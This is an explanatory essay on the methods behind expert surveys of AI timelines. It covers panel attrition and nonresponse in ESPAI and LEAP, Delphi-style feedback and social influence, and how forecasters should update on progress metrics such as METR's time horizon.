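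We also can't conclude that they hadn't changed their minds, because the study had little chance of detecting a real change (low statistical power). Zhang and colleagues write that within-person changes are difficult to test with a panel this small. As a rough calculation, if the 14-year shift with a p-value of 0.1 came from an ordinary test on the 50% year, the standard error was between eight and nine years. The true shift would have had to be about 24 years for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The largest shift between two rounds of ESPAI is about half that.

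Matching each person's answers across rounds makes a small sample more precise, because lasting differences between individuals partly cancel out. The standard error of the average change among n stayers is σ√(2(1−ρ)/n), where σ is the spread of answers within a round and ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. With two separate samples of n people, ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.5, 49 stayers measure a change as precisely as two separate samples of 98 people each. Even so, Zhang and colleagues got a more precise estimate from the 289 new respondents they surveyed on the same subject than from their few stayers.

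The new sample also gave a different answer from the panel. Its respondents, all authors at the same two conferences as in 2016, had a combined 50% year of 2060, against 2058 for the full 2016 sample when the team reanalysed it by the same method. The closeness of these dates is weak evidence that opinion in the field had hardly changed, because the new respondents read an easier definition, under which machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, so under the old definition the new sample might well have given a date later than 2060, which would be closer to the panel's.

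The people who replied again also differed from the rest of the 2016 sample from the start. In 2016 they gave HLMI a 31% chance by 2050, compared with 38% for the full sample. Of those who replied again, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Grace and colleagues found in every round up to 2023 that researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America, so losing the Asian-educated researchers would leave a more sceptical group. Comparing the panel's 2076 with the full sample's 2058 would suggest an 18-year delay, but four of those years came from differences in who replied.

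The results for narrower milestones conflict in a similar way. Among the new respondents, forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, and the date for an AI-written bestselling novel moved by almost 25 years. The returning respondents showed no significant change overall, and those given the fixed-probabilities form gave somewhat longer times (p = 0.04). Zhang and colleagues had changed the wording for everyone from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", which adds a step and should push dates later. The new wording could therefore explain the longer times, but not the new respondents' earlier dates. With fewer than ten matched pairs for each milestone, the panel is too small to resolve the conflict.

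### Nine months on the LEAP panel

LEAP has the larger matched sample. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth waves. In both waves, they forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 by spreading their probability over the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute then calculated each person's expected level.

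| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Changes in who responded can't explain these shifts, because the same people answered both times. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, halving the gap between the two groups. Among matched experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" by the eighth wave.

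Of the 264 respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level. Because the large moves nearly balance, much of the average rise must come from small upward moves among the 74%, unless a few people raised their forecasts by a very large amount. This is consistent with many people seeing the same news and adjusting slightly.

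The 26% who moved by more than a level are harder to interpret. Some will have had good reasons. Others may have read the scale differently the second time or forgotten their first answer. People who gave an extreme answer in the first wave would also tend to give a less extreme one in the second, even without news. The institute could estimate this noise by repeating a question to a random part of the panel after two weeks, when little about AI has changed. Without such a check, nobody can tell how much of the nine-month movement is real revision.

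The panel has also begun to lose members. It started with 339 experts, and the 264 matched participants include superforecasters, so more than a fifth of the original experts are missing from the comparison. If those who stopped answering had lost interest in AI, or had become too busy building it, the 0.20 would not describe them. The institute already holds their first-wave answers, so it could publish the leavers' term in the formula, which is how far those answers differed from the stayers'.

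LEAP's comparison concerns the scale of AI's impact, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their expected date for AGI. The matched evidence on dates still comes from 49 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues last surveyed three years before ChatGPT's release.

### Who answers the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

In the ESPAI, both the invitation list and the share of invitees who reply can change from round to round. The survey originally invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added a journal and three more conferences, and two of those conferences cover a wider range of AI topics. The added venues might have caused that round's 13-year drop in the median year for HLMI.

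Adding new venues probably didn't shift the 2023 forecasts much. Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the new venues and the original two held similar opinions. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 42% had not. To raise the average probability of HLMI by some date by five points, the newcomers' average would have had to differ from that of the others by about twelve points, and a gap that large would have been obvious in a sample of 2,778.

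The pool of researchers also changes within the original two venues, because a growing field brings in new doctoral students who may have formed their views after ChatGPT. AI Impacts writes to researchers individually, so it could identify those who answered in more than one round and report how their forecasts changed, as Zhang and colleagues did with the 2016 list.

Most people invited to these surveys never reply. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2024, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. It had to remove nearly a quarter of those replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake. These rates are not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

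The nonresponse bias in a survey's mean equals the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the difference in average answers between those who did and those who didn't, so a low response rate doesn't bias a result by itself. If 85% don't respond and their average probability is five percentage points lower than the respondents', the survey overstates the field's probability by a little over four points. With so many people missing, the bias is nearly as large as the difference, which nobody can observe directly.

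AI Impacts tries to keep the difference between people who answer and people who don't small. It pays respondents $50, announces the survey beforehand, sends several reminders and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Reminders seem to matter a lot. In 2022, the various invitations it tried drew response rates of 8% or 9%, and reminders raised the total to about 17%. In 2023 it also looked up public information on many people who hadn't answered, and found that women had responded at about 66% of the overall rate and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%.

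Researchers who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expect HLMI sooner than others do, so their underrepresentation should make the survey's date slightly too late, though the effect is probably small. Zhang and colleagues found that around 40% of authors at the two original conferences had studied in Asia, so at that response rate they would make up about 34% of respondents. If their average probability for some date were 20 points higher than everyone else's, this six-point shortfall in their share would lower the overall mean by about 1.2 points.

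Other groups may be missing too. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, doctoral students made up 33% of the respondents but 20% of the non-respondents, and the respondents had published less influential work on average. Such comparisons can't show whether people stayed away because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only twelve did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research.

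AI Impacts has one check on whether opinions affected who responded. The median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both in the full sample and among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that worried activists produced that figure, the survey's best-known number. It doesn't show whether people who expect HLMI soon are more willing to respond.

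A bias distorts comparisons between rounds mainly when it changes, because a constant bias affects both averages about equally. The response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 10% in 2024, and the share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. Questions near the end of the 2022 survey therefore reached an unusually persistent group, which makes them less comparable with 2023 than questions near the beginning.

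The ESPAI probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies more than it used to. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the 2024 round think these staff are under-represented because their companies publish less and less at the six venues. When a company stops publishing there, its staff are no longer invited, so checks on non-respondents cannot detect their absence. If they expect HLMI sooner than academics do, which is plausible given what they work on, each round has lost some of its earliest forecasts. The ESPAI's shift towards earlier dates would then understate the shift among AI researchers as a whole. LEAP deliberately recruits from these companies, so it could test this by publishing their staff's forecasts separately.

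### Answers that change because someone has answered before

Keeping the same respondents avoids turnover but introduces panel conditioning, a change in people's answers caused by having taken the survey before. An economist who forecasts AI progress every month for LEAP may start reading about benchmarks, which most economists don't do. The economist's forecasts may improve, but they become less typical of economists. Other respondents may repeat their earlier answers to look consistent, or get tired and put less thought into each wave. Reading about benchmarks would make the panel more responsive to news than the profession it represents, while repetition and fatigue would make it less responsive.

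The evidence on how much this affects AI forecasts is limited and indirect. Zhang and colleagues compared returning and new respondents in 2019 on whether human-level or high-level machines would be good or bad for humanity, and found no significant difference. But the two groups had read different definitions, and the returning respondents may have forgotten a 16-minute survey they took three years earlier. When AI Impacts expanded to six venues in 2023, the share of people who could have taken the survey before fell, and answers about extinction risk stayed much the same. Both results provide little evidence about a panel that meets every month.

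Conditioning also complicates the formula for stayers, leavers and joiners. If joiners give higher probabilities than stayers in the later round, the formula attributes the difference to the change in membership. But both groups might have started with the same views, and nine months of surveys might have changed the stayers' answers. A simple comparison of new and old members can't separate these two explanations. Attrition is a third possible explanation, since the old members are the ones who chose to stay.

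An organiser can separate them by recruiting more people than the first wave needs and holding back a random part of the list. If LEAP had recruited 400 experts and started with 300, the other 100 could have answered their first survey in the eighth wave. Because they were chosen at random, the held-back experts would differ from the original 300 only in never having taken the survey. Comparing their answers with those of the original experts still taking part would measure the combined effect of conditioning and attrition. The first-wave answers of those who had left would give an idea of how much of that effect was due to attrition. The drawbacks are a smaller panel for the first seven waves and the difficulty of persuading 100 prominent people to wait nine months for a survey.

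## What respondents see between rounds

Between rounds, organisers may show panelists nothing, their own earlier answers, a chart of everyone's answers, or other people's reasons. Some studies also bring panelists together to talk. Showing nothing gives the cleanest record of what each person thinks independently. Reminding panelists of their own earlier answers prevents accidental changes but may discourage real ones. Showing them other people's answers and reasons can spread information and clear up misunderstandings, but people may also move towards the majority just because it is the majority.

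### How Delphi and IDEA work

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, panelists learn each other's views without meeting. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical version. Panelists first name the issues they think matter, and a facilitator turns these into a questionnaire. Each panelist answers it privately, for example by giving the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The facilitator then sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Panelists can revise their answers, and the facilitator may ask anyone outside the quartiles to explain their answer anonymously. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the mean or median of the last round becomes the forecast.

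Because the answers are anonymous, a doctoral student can disagree with a famous professor without either of them knowing, and the professor can change an answer without embarrassment. Most studies use a shorter version that skips the open first round, stops after two or three rounds, and often shows panelists only an average.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between rounds. Each expert first investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ but don't have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. Suppose two experts give 2029 and 2060 for an AI-written bestseller. Discussion might reveal that only one of them would allow a human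 editor, which they couldn't have learned from seeing a median.

Talking hasn't clearly improved accuracy, though. In the experiments that Rowe and Wright cite, groups who estimated, talked and estimated again did better than Delphi groups in two, worse in one, and not notably differently in three. Rowe and Wright suspect that discussion gives too much weight to whoever is most vocal or eloquent.

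### Whether accuracy rises along with agreement

Panelists' answers generally converge over the rounds of a Delphi study, but they can converge on a wrong answer. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they can check. They can then compare the accuracy of the final average with that of the first-round average, when nobody had seen anyone else's answer.

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted the studies that made this comparison or compared Delphi with a separate group of people who never interacted. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

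The twelve-to-two count overstates the evidence for Delphi. Only five of the twelve favourable studies reported a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and two of those may have analysed the same data. Another five found Delphi better more often than not, or by a margin that was not significant. The remaining two found a benefit only under some conditions. The count also gives every study the same weight, regardless of size. In one of the two unfavourable studies, Delphi groups became less accurate on seven of eight questions, and in the other on three of four.

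Two results are useful for AI surveys because they suggest that the effect of repeated rounds depends on the question. In one, staff at a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. In the other, from a single 1984 study, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. That is only mildly encouraging for AI timelines, because a timeline also includes a judgement about whether the milestone will ever be reached.

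Most of the experiments used students, who often answered general-knowledge questions such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. Someone who has no idea may sensibly move towards the group's average, even though the others' guesses are just as uninformed. AI researchers know far more about AI than the students knew about Jupiter, but Rowe and Wright warn that expertise helps more in judging the present state of a field than in predicting how it will change.

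The type of feedback seems to matter too. In some experiments, people who answered again without feedback did at least as well as people who saw the group's average. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, one group answered again with no feedback, another saw averages, and a third saw only other people's reasons. The third group changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and their accuracy improved most. If this holds for AI experts, a survey that sends its panel only the median leaves out the more useful feedback.

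Extra rounds may add little. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an online game in which people in groups of six estimated a proportion three times. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error was 11.9 in the first round, 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. Even the early drop in individual error may not make a survey's headline forecast more accurate. A group's average is usually closer to the truth than most of its members' estimates, so people can reduce their own errors by moving towards the average without improving it.

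### Why influence helps some groups and misleads others

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions and could then revise their answers. Some saw the average of the other participants' answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw neither. Feedback made the answers less diverse without making the group's collective answer more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, and people became more confident but no more accurate.

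Forecasters who see the group's mean can move closer together without adding any information. Suppose five forecasters expect a milestone in 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2070. They see that their mean is 2050, and each moves halfway towards it. The new answers run from about 2042 to 2060, and the mean is still 2050. The range has halved, so the group looks much surer. If the milestone arrives in 2038, it was inside the original range but is outside the new one.

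The mean moves only if people on one side of it revise more than people on the other. In general, if person i gives the answer xᵢ and moves a fraction wᵢ of the way towards the mean, then

change in the mean = −covariance of wᵢ and xᵢ

If only the two forecasters with the latest dates move halfway, the mean falls from 2050 to 2047. This makes the mean more accurate if the other three held firm because they knew more, but less accurate if they were just stubborn. Feedback therefore improves the group's average when forecasters whose dates are on the same side of the average as the true date revise less than everyone else.

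In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people for numerical estimates, such as the calories in food. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, where everyone has about the same influence, a centralised network, where many people see the answer of the same well-connected person, or a control condition. Social influence made the group's estimates more accurate in the decentralised networks and undermined their accuracy in the centralised ones. When everyone follows one person, the average moves towards that person's answer, whether or not it is a good one.

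This seems to favour Delphi, since panelists who all see the same median have roughly equal influence, while a live discussion can become a network centred on the most famous expert. However, Lorenz and colleagues also showed people a simple average and found no collective gain, so equal influence is not enough. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out why such results conflict. They concluded that the effect of social influence depends on both the network's structure and the distribution of people's first answers.

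For example, suppose the true value is 100, eight people guess about 100 and two guess 1,000. The average is about 280, so the group would usually get closer to 100 by adopting the guess of one person chosen at random. If the guesses were spread evenly around 100, the average would already be close to 100, and adopting one person's guess would usually make the group less accurate.

Forecasts of AI timelines are heavily skewed, like the guesses in the first case. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the mean was more than twice the median. Showing those respondents the mean would pull most of them towards much later dates, while showing them the median would pull the few with very late dates towards earlier ones. Nobody can check which would make the forecasts more accurate until the milestone arrives, but an organiser can record who changed their forecasts and why. *Improving Collective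 Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that influence can make a biased group appear to agree on a value far from the truth, and proposes using differences in how people respond to influence to improve the group's estimate.

### Months of argument about AI risk

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters forecast alone and then argued in teams, so they saw far more than a summary of each other's answers. The organisers offered them incentives to share their best arguments. After four months, neither group had changed the other's forecasts much. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

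If the groups had disagreed mainly because each knew things the other didn't, four months of argument should have brought them closer. Each side may instead have doubted the other's judgement. A superforecaster could think that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI-risk experts, while an expert could think that success in forecasting elections is little evidence of skill in forecasting a new technology. Events during the tournament couldn't settle the matter, because a forecast for 2100 is open to dispute even if the forecaster did well on short-term questions. More generally, Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

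The tournament doesn't show that feedback is useless. Extinction is a question of whether something will happen, and the 1984 Delphi study found no benefit from feedback on questions of that kind. Arguments may help more when people are forecasting an easily observed milestone a few years away and disagree because they have read the question differently.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used the more restrained Delphi format. It surveyed 272 experts in September 2025 and invited them to revise their answers in October and November. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They also rated how vulnerable different groups were and how responsible each was for dealing with the risk. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers, the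 anonymous comments, and a language model's summary of those comments.

Saeri and colleagues report the resulting ratings but not how far the answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the three rounds produced the agreement in the results or the experts already agreed in September. Someone could work this out from the public data, but they would need to compare the same people across rounds, because only 214 of the 272 completed all three.

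The written comments show that at least some experts read the feedback and resisted it. One was surprised that so few others thought the arts and recreation sector was at high risk from toxic content. Another complained that colleagues were treating users as innocent victims when users often provoke AI systems into producing it. These comments are only weak evidence that respondents didn't simply conform, because people who quietly moved towards the majority had less reason to write anything.

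After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues write that the method exposed these disagreements without resolving them. The experts agreed more about vulnerability, especially at the top of the five-point scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

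Part of that gap comes from how the study defines consensus. At least 90% of answers must lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% must equal it (an appendix says more than 50%). If the median is 5, the highest rating, at least half of the experts chose 5, which is already close to the 60% threshold. If the median is 3, answers can spread in both directions, and far fewer than half may equal 3. A Delphi study of timelines could avoid this by reporting how the spread of forecast dates changed from round to round.

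### Published results as feedback

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI doesn't show respondents a summary of earlier answers during the survey, but its invitations link to documents from the 2022 or 2023 survey. The paper reporting the first round was the sixteenth most discussed scientific paper of 2017, so some researchers know earlier results without opening the link. They may anchor on those results, starting from a number they have seen and adjusting too little.

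AI Impacts defends the links by arguing that the documents don't give much prominence to extinction risk, so they shouldn't affect who responds. But seeing the median year from an earlier survey could still affect the date a respondent gives. AI Impacts could test this by randomly leaving the link out of half the invitations. It has already tried different logos and affiliations in its invitations and got similar response rates.

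The links probably have little effect. If one respondent in five knows the previous result and moves their own answer halfway towards it, the average answer moves a tenth of the way towards the old one. A true drop of just over 14 years would then appear as 13 years, which is the drop AI Impacts reported between 2022 and 2023. Anchoring on the survey's own earlier results makes rounds look more alike, so it can't have produced that drop.

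Other published forecasts could have the opposite effect. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. If researchers often hear such forecasts and move their own towards them, the survey will record a shift that looks like learning. The shift may even be justified, because laboratory leaders know about unpublished work, but they also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

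LEAP's results may also have influenced its panelists. The Forecasting Research Institute had published results from the first wave by November 2025, about five months before it repeated the question on AI's impact. The gap between experts and superforecasters then halved, which would fit superforecasters reading the experts' answers and moving towards them. But if both groups had only moved towards each other's published averages, the experts' average would have fallen. Instead it rose, and the superforecasters ended slightly above the experts' original average. Something else, perhaps news about AI, must have pushed both groups up. The institute could ask panelists whether they had read the earlier results, then compare the revisions of those who had and those who hadn't. Sending the results to a random half of the panel would be a better test, because panelists who chose to read them might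 differ in other ways from those who didn't.

An organiser who wants both a trend and the best possible forecast can collect two answers in each round. Panelists answer before seeing that round's feedback, then read the summary and reasons and answer again. The organiser can measure the trend by comparing first answers across rounds, since feedback from the same round hasn't affected them. The second answers may be better forecasts. The first answers still aren't fully independent of feedback, because panelists will remember some of what they read in earlier rounds.

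### Showing people their own earlier answers

Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's previous answers in later rounds to save the experts work. This makes leaving an answer alone the easiest choice, so an unchanged rating could reflect a firm belief or haste. If a survey does this after a year rather than a month, it may also hide the revision that the passage of time alone calls for, because an expert can leave last year's "50% by 2040" in place without allowing for the year that has passed.

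On the other hand, people who can't see their earlier answers may change them by accident. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, people who answered again without feedback changed their forecasts more than those who read reasons, with no comparable gain in accuracy. It is hard to judge how large this problem is for AI forecasts. Rowe and Wright cite a 1967 review in which the correlation between people's repeated probability estimates was above 0.88 in all but one study, but this could reflect either stable beliefs or memory of earlier answers. Psychologists have also found that people who give a middle estimate first adjust too little from it when they give a range. This is anchoring on one's own number within a single sitting. Neither AI Impacts nor the Forecasting Research Institute appears to have published a test of it between rounds.

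LEAP could test how seeing their earlier answers affects its matched panelists. When it next repeats a question, it could show a random half of them their earlier answers before they respond and show the other half nothing. For each half, the institute would fit a line that predicts the new answers from the old ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people whose old answers differed by ten points still differ by ten points on average, and a slope of 0 would mean that the difference disappears.

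Suppose that seeing an old answer draws people a fraction a of the way back to it from the answer they would otherwise have given. If b is the slope among people who saw nothing, then

slope among people who saw their old answers = a + (1 − a) × b

With slopes of 0.6 and 0.8, a is 0.5, so the display has halved people's revisions. Splitting the 264 matched panelists into two groups of 132 would give a standard error of about 0.09 for the difference between the slopes. A true difference of 0.2 would be statistically significant more often than not, but one of 0.1 usually would not be.

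The display could have suppressed careless changes as well as sensible ones, so an a of 0.5 would not mean that it had made the forecasts worse. To find out, the institute could compare the two groups' accuracy on questions that resolve within a few months. It could also ask a third group for fresh answers, then show them their old ones and let them correct either. Their corrections would show how many of the changes people meant to make.

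## Bringing a new progress metric into the next round

Between rounds, panelists also see news about AI, including new results on progress metrics, which are repeated measurements of what AI systems can do, such as benchmark scores. An organiser who shows the panel a new result hopes it will improve the forecasts. But the result describes today's systems and the milestone may be decades away, so panelists have to judge how much the result helps them predict the date.

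### How far a reading should move a forecast

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that machines will be able to do all software engineering by 2035, and that new benchmark results will come out before the next round. The expert thinks a high score has a 60% chance of appearing if the milestone will arrive by 2035 and a 30% chance if it won't. Bayes' rule gives the forecast the expert should hold after seeing a high score:

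(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%

The 0.18 is the chance that the milestone is near and the score is high, and the 0.39 is the total chance of a high score. If no high score appears, the same reasoning gives

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.61 ≈ 20%

The forecast rises after a high score because a high score is twice as likely if the milestone is near as it is if the milestone is not. If a high score were 60% likely either way, the forecast should stay at 30%, however impressive the score looked.

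A missing high score should lower the expert's forecast, but it is easy to overlook because nobody announces it. The expert has a 39% chance of moving up to 46% and a 61% chance of moving down to 20%, which averages out at the original 30%. If someone raises their forecast after good results but doesn't lower it after poor ones, it will drift upwards regardless of how much AI progresses.

The same rule applies to a cumulative forecast. Suppose the expert gives 30% to arrival by 2035, 30% to 2036–2050 and 40% to later or never, and puts the chance of a high score at 60%, 40% and 22.5% in those three cases. After a high score, the probabilities become 46%, 31% and 23%. If cumulative probability rises linearly within each period, the median year moves from 2045 to 2037, even though the score is only modestly informative. Without a high score, the median moves to just after 2050.

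### Asking for the revision in advance

Once a result is out, people can easily persuade themselves that they had expected it or that it proves what they already thought. An organiser can reduce this by asking for four probabilities before the result is out: that the milestone arrives by 2035, that the score is high, that the milestone arrives by 2035 if the score is high, and that it does if the score isn't. The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the chance of each result. An expert who gives 30%, 39%, 46% and 25% has made a mistake, because the weighted average is 33%. The survey software can flag the mismatch and let the expert choose which number to change.

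The Forecasting Research Institute has built a method called conditional trees around such questions. Interviewers ask experts which events in the next few years would most change their minds about a distant outcome, and arrange the events as branches. Forecasters then estimate the chance of each event, and the chance of the distant outcome if that event happens. The institute first applied the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

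The organiser can also use the answers to decide which metrics are worth including in a survey. In the example, the expected size of the revision is about 13 percentage points (a 39% chance of moving up 16 points and a 61% chance of moving down 10). A more spectacular result might have a 6% chance of occurring if the milestone is near and a 3% chance if it isn't. It would also raise the forecast to 46%, but it probably won't happen, so the expected revision is only a little over one point. Panelists asked to name a result that would change their minds will often think of something spectacular, so the organiser should also ask how likely it is.

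Three metrics that can each come out high or low give a conditional tree eight branches, which is too many for most panels, so one or two metrics are a sensible limit. Each condition also needs to specify the exact metric, its version, the date and who will publish the result. A few ranges work better than a single threshold, because a single threshold treats a result just short of it the same as no progress.

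When the result arrives, the organiser can compare each expert's actual revision with the one they stated in advance. An expert who said 46% and now says 60% may have seen other news, or may not have thought hard about the first answer. An expert can also have a good reason to depart from the stated revision, for example if a company trained its model on questions very like those in the benchmark, making a high score weaker evidence of progress than the expert had assumed. Stating a revision in advance may also make people feel bound to it. The organiser can check for this by asking only a random half of the panel the conditional questions.

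### METR's time horizon

Timeline forecasters use METR's time horizon more than any other progress metric. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons are measured in the time people need, and the model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

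The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's fitted curve is logistic, so these two figures determine its slope. Between them, task length doubles about 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. A panelist who reads "nearly five hours" as the length of task the model can do reliably overestimates that length by a factor of ten.

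Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually describe the trend by its doubling time. If the horizon is now H, doubles every d months, and must reach H* before some milestone arrives, the wait in months is

d × log₂(H* / H)

Many published timelines use this formula, usually adjusted for a trend that speeds up or slows down. It needs a current reading, a growth rate and a required horizon, and a new METR result directly supplies only the current reading.

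### A new reading in the middle of LEAP's eighth wave

The LEAP panel's eighth wave is a good test of how panelists use a metric because they forecast the time horizon itself. The 80% horizon on record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. Panelists forecast how high it would get by the end of the year and what year it would reach eight hours.

| Group | Median horizon, end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours |
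|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The horizon grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply that the doubling time will lengthen to about two and a half years or more. Because the record can only rise, the year by which an expert gives eight hours a 50% chance should also be the year in which their median horizon reaches eight hours, so each expert can check one answer against the other.

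Some experts may expect such a slowdown. But the gap also resembles the one between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, since panelists gave a value for a date in one question and a date for a value in the other. The superforecasters' medians are more consistent with each other and imply a doubling time of between 10 and 20 months after 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute could count how many panelists gave consistent answers, which the group medians can't show.

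On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians. Anyone answering after that date could rule out every value below 3.1 hours, barring a correction by METR.

An analyst should therefore split the answers by date, leaving out those from 8 May itself because nobody knows who had seen the news by then. A simple comparison of early and late answers isn't enough. People who wait until the last days of a survey may be busier than the rest, or work at companies where AI takes up more of their time, and so they may have given different forecasts anyway. The analyst can look at how the same two groups differed on a similar question in an earlier wave, then subtract:

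effect of the news = (late − early, this wave) − (late − early, earlier wave)

Doublings are a sensible unit for these differences because horizons grow by doubling. If late respondents' answers are 0.6 doublings higher than early respondents' in this wave, and the same people's answers were 0.2 higher in an earlier wave, the news accounts for 0.4. This assumes the gap would have stayed at 0.2 without the news.

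But a few days of late answers give only an imprecise estimate. Suppose 30 of 300 respondents answer after the news, and individual forecasts have a standard deviation of one doubling. Using this wave alone, the difference between the two groups then has a margin of error of almost 0.4 doublings, as large as the effect. The institute would learn more by showing the new reading to a random half of those who had already answered and asking them again. It could also repeat the AGI question. The published medians show panelists' forecasts for the time horizon and for AGI, but not how much a surprise in one would change their forecast of the other.

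### Corrected readings and missing tasks

A metric's value can also change when the AI systems it measures haven't. In January 2026 METR moved to a new version of its task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Comparing figures from before and after either revision would therefore overstate or understate AI progress.

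The effect of a 20% cut in the horizon depends on what the panel is forecasting. If the horizon doubles every four months, the cut delays the forecast date by only 1.3 months, which is negligible for a milestone in the 2030s. For LEAP's question about the end of 2026, the same cut would reduce 3 hours 6 minutes to about 2 hours 29 minutes, below all three groups' medians. Changes to the estimated growth rate matter more for distant milestones. With ten doublings to go, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months.

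Organisers can guard against changes to the metric by naming its version in the question and saying what happens if METR replaces that version. When a new version appears, they should show panelists earlier models' scores on it, so that everyone sees one consistent series.

The best models are the hardest to measure because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR's range for Opus 4.5 on the old suite had an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, METR described readings above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks, and could say only that the Mythos preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. If a 20-hour model and a 100-hour model would both produce that reading, it can't be used to distinguish the faster kind of progress from the slower kind. The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer because it is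 much shorter.

Benchmarks with a maximum score can also mislead panelists once models get close to it. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, and the best model's score goes from 40% to 70%, then 93%, then 95%. A panel might conclude that progress has nearly stopped, when models have only run out of questions to get right. An organiser should start using a harder benchmark before this happens, and show panelists several models' scores on both so they can connect the two series.

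### Counting the same evidence twice

Organisers often show several metrics at once, and panelists may treat each as separate evidence. They should instead consider how surprising each result is given the ones they already know. In the earlier example, a reading with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised a 30% forecast to 46%. A second, independent reading of the same strength would raise it to 63%. But if the second benchmark tests much the same skills on the same model, a high score on the first already makes a high score on the second likely. If the second score follows automatically from the first, the forecast should stay at 46%.

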